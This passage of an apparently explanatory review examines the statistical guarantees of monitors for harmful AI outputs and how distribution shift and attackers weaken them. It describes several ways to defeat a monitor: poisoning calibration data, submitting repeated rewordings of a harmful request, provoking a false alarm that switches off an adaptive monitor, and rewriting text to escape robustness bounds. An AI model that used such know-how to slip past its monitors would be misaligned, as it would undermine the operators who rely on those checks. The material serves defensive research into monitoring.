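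Importance sampling requires the model's weights, or at least the ability to build an altered model and calculate probabilities under both models. The developer can do this, but most outside testers can't. Pernice and Aranguri suggest a related shortcut, which measures the failure rate at several points between the real model and one that fails often, then extrapolates back to the real model. It works for any test with a pass or fail result, including a long conversation, but they warn that the straight line used to extrapolate is only an observed pattern.

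It also needs a judge that recognises failures. A capable model might cause harm that the judge classifies as harmless, and reweighting would not reveal it. The method also needs failures to happen, and Schwarzer and Niekum object that inducing many severe failures can itself be dangerous. The danger is small for written answers that stay in a log, but it is a real concern for agents that can act, as when cybersecurity exercises reached outside systems through a misconfiguration.

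Neither Angell and colleagues' method nor the shortcut finds kinds of query that the developer left out, since both start from the developer's queries. Importance sampling over inputs could find them, but it requires knowing how likely each input is. Wu and Hilton could calculate this because they had defined the inputs themselves, but nobody has a formula for how likely each request from a real user is.

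If the developer can name the rare kind of query and estimate its share of traffic, a simpler version is enough. Suppose one query in 10,000 contains encoded text, and the developer scores 1,000 encoded queries separately. If 20 of them (2%) have an elicitation probability above 0.5, encoded queries add about two in a million to the share of all queries above that level. Finding 20 such encoded queries by sampling traffic at random would take about ten million queries.

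## How adversaries and shifting inputs break the guarantees

Distribution shift does the most damage when the target error rate is very low, which is when operators turn to extreme value theory. At such rates, a shift that barely affects most statistics can raise the error rate to many times the target.

### Small shifts and very low error rates

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. A false alarm is the event that a harmless case scores above the threshold, so if a shift moves the distribution of harmless scores by a distance d, the false alarm rate can rise by at most d. The table shows the effect of a distance of 0.001 on different targets.

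| Target false alarm rate | Highest possible rate after the shift | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 11-fold |
| 0.001% | 0.101% | 101-fold |

In the last row, a service with a billion cases a day would have about a million false alarms a day instead of 10,000. An ordinary shift can cause this worst case. It happens if one harmless case in 1,000 is now of a kind missing from the calibration data, and the monitor scores all such cases above the threshold.

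Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound that allows every calibration case to come from a different distribution. They point out that an added error of fixed size can be a substantial increase when the target error rate is extremely low. Their bound depends on how much the distributions of the scores differ, which can be much less than the distributions of the cases do. For example, if users switch from English to French and the monitor's scores have the same distribution in both languages, the false alarm rate stays the same.

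The effect of a shift also depends on whether the unusual cases appear in calibration or in deployment. Barber and colleagues consider calibration data in which a share ε of cases is arbitrary and the rest come from the same distribution as future cases. If the cases are independent, the error rate is at most α/(1 − ε), where α is the target rate. With ε = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, this limit is only about 0.1% above the target, so the arbitrary cases do almost no harm to the false alarm rate. The same share of arbitrary cases appearing only in deployment can multiply that rate by 101.

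Those odd calibration cases can still badly harm detection. If they all score very high, they make up the top 0.1% of the sample, so a threshold that only 0.001% of the sample exceeds lies among them, far above ordinary scores. The monitor then meets its false alarm target but misses nearly every failure. An attacker who could add cases to the calibration data would want this result.

### Distributions that differ only in the tail

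Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even a tiny distance between two distributions does not protect forecasts of the worst case, under two common measures of distance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average evidence that one case provides for telling the distributions apart, and the 1-Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which scores must move to turn one distribution into the other.

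Their proof starts with fit scores that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the score that one input in N exceeds is ln N. In deployment, a share 2/N of the scores comes from a copy of that distribution shifted up by ln N + D, which raises that score to at least ln N + D. For any fixed D, however large, both measures shrink to zero as N grows.

With N = 1,000,000 and D = 10, the one-in-a-million score rises from 13.8 to at least 23.8. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is below 0.00004 and the Wasserstein distance is below 0.00005. A sample of 10,000 deployment scores has a 98% chance of containing no shifted scores.

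An alarm set at 13.8 still works fairly well under this shift, because its false alarm rate rises only from one in a million to three in a million. The increase can't be larger, since the total variation distance is at most two in a million. The highest score, however, can exceed the forecast by any amount.

A developer can protect a forecast by assuming a limit on how much more common high scores are in deployment than in the fit set. If they are at most ten times as common, Schwarzer and Niekum show that it is enough to forecast for a deployment ten times as large. In the earlier Gumbel-tail example, this would raise the highest elicitation probability expected among 100,000 queries from 0.017 to 0.065. Under the same assumption, an operator could protect an alarm by dividing q by ten. But the factor of ten has to come from outside the data, and it has no obvious limit when someone is choosing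 the inputs.

They also used the password game to test a shift on a language model. When they drew the fit sets only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment sets from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. The typical error grew from a factor of nearly 60 to about 5,000. Forecastability training with the same split cut the squared error by a factor of 58.7, almost as much as without the shift. But the training included samples from the shifted distribution, so the experiment doesn't test an unanticipated shift.

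### Drift and deliberate selection

Natural shifts can be large, but they don't depend on where the monitor is weak. Barber and colleagues give an example from the 2020 US presidential election, in which counties reported their results at different times. The researchers calibrated prediction intervals on 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and tested them on 1,957 counties elsewhere. The intervals should have contained 90% of the results but contained only 74%.

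The standard theory of shifting inputs assumes that the new distribution of inputs is fixed in advance, independent of the particular calibration data collected. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) contrasts this case, ordinary covariate shift, with feedback covariate shift, where the new distribution depends on those data. An attacker who studies a monitor creates this kind of dependence, and can also keep adjusting the attack.

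Simple trial and error can defeat a fairly good monitor. In the earlier invented example, a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate catches 75% of failures. Suppose an attacker writes ten working versions of a harmful request, and their scores vary independently. The chance that the monitor flags all ten is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. The false alarm rate is still 1%, because harmless requests haven't changed.

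An attacker who has to try the versions on the live service will set off three alarms on average before one gets through, which gives the operator a chance to investigate the account, but an attacker with a copy of the monitor sets off none. Either way, the operator can't put a useful bound on the shift in advance, because the total variation distance between the old and new failure scores can be close to 1. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee its error rate on a new case that bears no resemblance to the earlier data.

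### Reweighting the calibration data

An operator who knows how the mix of cases has changed can reweight the calibration data to match. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) weight each calibration case by the ratio of its probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one. The new case is weighted the same way, and its score is treated as infinite when setting the threshold. The threshold is the lowest score with at most a share α of the total weight above it.

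This restores the guarantee exactly if the ratios are right and the shift changed only how common each kind of input is. For an alarm, inputs of the same kind must still receive the same distribution of scores.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target error rate of 10% and 5,000 random splits of the data. The error rate of ordinary conformal prediction averaged 9.8% without a shift and 17.8% with one. Reweighting reduced the average under the shift to 9.2%. The researchers created the shift themselves and used the true weights, so the result doesn't include error from estimating the weights.

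Reweighting also reduces the amount of useful data. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(Σw)²/Σw².

Suppose 1% of 100,000 harmless calibration requests involve computer code, and code requests later grow to 50% of traffic. Each code request gets a weight of 50 and every other request a weight of about 0.5. The effective sample size is then about 4,000.

The lowest possible target error rate α also rises, from 1/(n + 1) to the new case's share of the total weight. For a code request, this share is 50 in about 100,000, or one in 2,000. At any lower target, the monitor would never flag a code request.

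The ratio is infinite for kinds of cases that the calibration data could never contain, so the method doesn't apply to them. An attacker who looks for inputs missing from the calibration data is searching for exactly these cases.

When the shift is gradual but unknown, an operator can give recent cases more weight. Barber and colleagues multiply the weight by a factor ρ, such as 0.99, for each step back in time. Angelopoulos and colleagues include a version of the resulting guarantee in their textbook and recommend favouring recent data. The weights have to be fixed in advance, but the guarantee still holds in full if the data turn out to be exchangeable.

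Barber and colleagues tried this on Australian electricity records from 1996 to 1999, again with a 10% target. The error rate was 14.8% for ordinary conformal prediction and 11.0% with the weights. When they shuffled the records to remove the drift, the ordinary method's error rate was 10.1%.

This approach works much less well when the target error rate is very low. With ρ = 0.99, all past cases together have a weight of at most 99, so the method can't support an error rate below one in 100. A target of 0.00001 requires ρ to be at least 0.99999. If the distribution moves by a total variation distance of at most ε per case, the bound on the extra error is 2ε/(1 − ρ). Keeping that bound below the target requires ε to be below 5 × 10⁻¹¹, so the distribution could move by no more than 0.00005 over a million cases. After a sudden change, such as a new model version, the bound on the extra error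 is ρ^k once k new cases have arrived. With ρ = 0.99999, this bound takes about 1.15 million cases to fall to 0.00001.

These are upper bounds, and the actual error may be much smaller. But an operator who relies on the guarantee has only the bound.

### Correcting the threshold after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, need no assumption about how the distribution changes. They adjust the error rate used to calculate the threshold after every case:

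α_(t+1) = α_t + γ·(α − err_t).

Here α is the long-run target error rate, γ is a step size, and err_t is 1 if the method made an error on case t and 0 otherwise. For an alarm calibrated on harmless cases, an error is a false alarm. Each false alarm lowers α_t, which raises the threshold, and each case without one lowers the threshold slightly. While α_t is below zero, the threshold is infinite.

The method requires feedback on whether it has made an error. Gibbs and Candès tested it on forecasts of stock market volatility, where the outcome is available the next day. An operator can also identify false alarms by reviewing every alarm promptly, but missed failures stay hidden because they are among the cases nobody reviewed. To control misses with the same rule, the operator would have to find them some other way, and each step would then require an actual failure rather than an ordinary case.

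In the market test, the target error rate was 10%, and the forecasts used the previous 1,250 trading days. Over two-year windows, the adaptive method's error rate stayed within the range expected from independent errors at 10%. The ordinary method's rate went well outside that range, for example on shares in the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The paper shows four stocks chosen because the ordinary method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method worked well on all twelve stocks the researchers examined. A 10% target gives the method about 50 errors to learn from in two years, but at a target of 0.00001, daily forecasts would produce one error in about 400 years.

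Gibbs and Candès prove that after T cases, starting from α₁, the average error rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ).

The proof uses only the update rule and the fact that α_t never goes far outside the range from 0 to 1, so it holds even if an adversary chooses every case. With the paper's step size of 0.005 and α₁ = α = 0.00001, the bound is about 201/T. It falls to the size of the target after about 20 million cases, which would take half an hour for a service with a billion cases a day and 55 years for one with 1,000.

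The guarantee against too many false alarms takes effect much sooner, but only because each false alarm disables the monitor. A single false alarm lowers α_t by almost 0.005, to well below zero. Each case without an alarm then raises it by only 0.00000005, so the monitor can't raise another alarm for about 100,000 cases, which keeps the false alarm rate at one in 100,000. Anyone who could provoke a false alarm with a harmless but odd-looking request could disable the monitor for those 100,000 cases.

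If harmless scores fall after an update, the old threshold is too high and failures go unflagged. Correcting it is slow because α_t has to climb in the same tiny steps. It needs 200,000 cases to reach 0.01 and 20 million to reach 1. A step size of 0.000001 would prevent one false alarm from switching the monitor off, but α_t would then need 100 billion cases to reach 1.

For accuracy over shorter periods, the original analysis also assumed that the size of the shift was known, that the data followed a particular kind of random process, and that nobody refitted the forecasting model. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes all three assumptions with a method that also adapts to changes in the size of the shift. The method still learns from observed outcomes, so it doesn't help with failures that nobody discovers.

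### Allowing for a bounded change to the input

Robust conformal prediction replaces assumptions about the distribution with a limit on what an attacker can do to each input. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler and colleagues (2022) assume the attacker can move an input, such as an image, by a distance of at most δ. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, average the resulting scores, which lie between 0 and 1, and convert the average to the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Moving the input by δ changes this smoothed score by at most δ/σ, so raising the threshold by δ/σ preserves the error guarantee.

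Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) found that the original guarantee left out the error that arises in practice from estimating the average with a limited number of noisy copies. Their version, in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, accounts for that error.

Raising the threshold of an alarm calibrated on harmless cases is the wrong defence against attackers, because it prevents extra false alarms but makes the alarm miss more failures. Suppose smoothed scores follow the earlier invented example, and attackers can move them by 0.5. At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, the threshold is 3.09 and the monitor catches 46% of failures. Raising the threshold to 3.59 ensures that altered harmless cases don't cause extra false alarms, but the monitor then catches only 28% of failures, or 14% if attackers also lower the failures' scores by 0.5.

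To keep catching 46% of failures under attack, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 2.59. The false alarm rate on unaltered cases would then be nearly five in 1,000.

The limit δ makes sense for small changes to the pixels of an image. It is harder to justify for text, because an attacker can rewrite a whole request without changing its meaning. Such rewrites can change a model's probability of giving a harmful answer by many orders of magnitude, as in the earlier rewording experiments. A limit large enough to cover them might leave the monitor with no useful threshold.

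### Estimating the smallest successful attack

Researchers have also used extreme value theory to estimate how much an attacker must change an input to fool a classifier. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng et al., 2018) proposed the best-known method, the CLEVER score.

The score starts from the classifier's margin, the amount by which its output for the correct label exceeds its output for another label. If the margin is 2 and can't fall by more than 4 per unit of distance anywhere nearby, an attacker has to move the input by at least 0.5. That maximum rate, the steepest slope, is hard to find, so the method estimates it. It measures the slope at many random points around the input, keeps the highest value from each batch, and fits the limiting distribution for maxima, with a negative tail index, to those values. The estimate is the distribution's upper limit.

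Ian Goodfellow objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) that CLEVER only estimates a lower bound on the change needed to fool a network, so a smaller change might still fool it. Some networks have outputs that are nearly flat almost everywhere and change abruptly in a few places. Random samples almost always miss those places, so the CLEVER score can be high for a network that a tiny change would fool.

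This is the same problem as a rare kind of input missing from a fit set. Suppose that, in the example above, slopes of 400 occur in one billionth of the surrounding region. Half a million random points would have a 0.05% chance of including any point that steep, so the estimate would almost certainly stay at 0.5, although a change of 0.005 might be enough. An attacker doesn't choose points at random and may go directly to the steep part.

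Weng and colleagues responded in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) with a version for networks that put their inputs through a step with no useful slope, such as rounding. It replaces that step with a smooth approximation when calculating slopes. This deals with a known source of the problem, but the evaluator has to know where the flat step is, and the result is still an estimate. The score can help compare networks, but a high score doesn't prove that no small attack exists.

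### Rejecting inputs that lie far from the training data

*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory to decide when an image classifier should refuse to answer. The method, SPADE, measures in the classifier's internal representation how far an image lies from training images of the predicted class. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest such distances within each class and rejects an image whose distance is too extreme for the predicted class.

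The proof for adversarial images follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a dog so that the classifier labels it a cat. SPADE accepts the label only if the altered picture lies within some distance B of a training picture of a cat. Suppose also that, with probability 1 − τ, the original dog was at least a distance A from that cat. The attacker must then have moved the picture by at least A − B in the internal representation. If a change of one unit in the image moves the representation by at most K units, the change to the image was at least

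(A − B)/K.

SPADE therefore rejects smaller successful attacks with probability at least 1 − τ, but the theorem does not cover larger ones. The bound is weak if K is large. With A − B = 0.4 and K = 100, it covers only changes smaller than 0.004. Demanding more confidence lowers A and raises B, which can remove the guarantee altogether. Atienza and colleagues report that the bound was positive in their experiments. But the probability 1 − τ applies to images drawn at random, and an attacker can start from an image of a dog that already looks unusually like a cat.

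The experiments used a simple one-step attack with pixel changes of 0.001 to 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, the largest change is about one brightness level out of 255, while common tests allow about eight. The table gives averages over the four attack sizes for SPADE and a simpler detector that uses the distance to nearby training images without fitting a tail. The ranking measure is the chance that a detector scores a random attacked image above a random genuine one.

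| Image collection | Detector | Ranking measure | Genuine images rejected when 95% of attacks are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SPADE | 86.1% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance alone | 85.8% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | SPADE | 84.5% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Distance alone | 83.7% | 56.0% |

The fitted tail made little difference. Either detector would have to reject more than half of all genuine images to catch 95% of these attacks, far above the false alarm rates that make extreme value theory attractive. On unaltered but unfamiliar images, the simpler detector, which used distance alone, was slightly better in most of the tests on the large ImageNet collection. SPADE needed fewer training images, however. Its accuracy stayed stable when the researchers discarded most of them, while the simpler detector's did not.

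SPADE's ranking measure on CIFAR-10 also barely changed with the size of the attack, rising from 85.96% at 0.001 to 86.24% at 0.004. One likely explanation is that the detector mostly recognised images that were already hard to classify, which a tiny change can cause the classifier to mislabel. The attack was designed to fool only the classifier. An attacker who knew about SPADE could look for changes that fool the classifier while keeping the image close to the training data, but the experiments didn't test such attacks.
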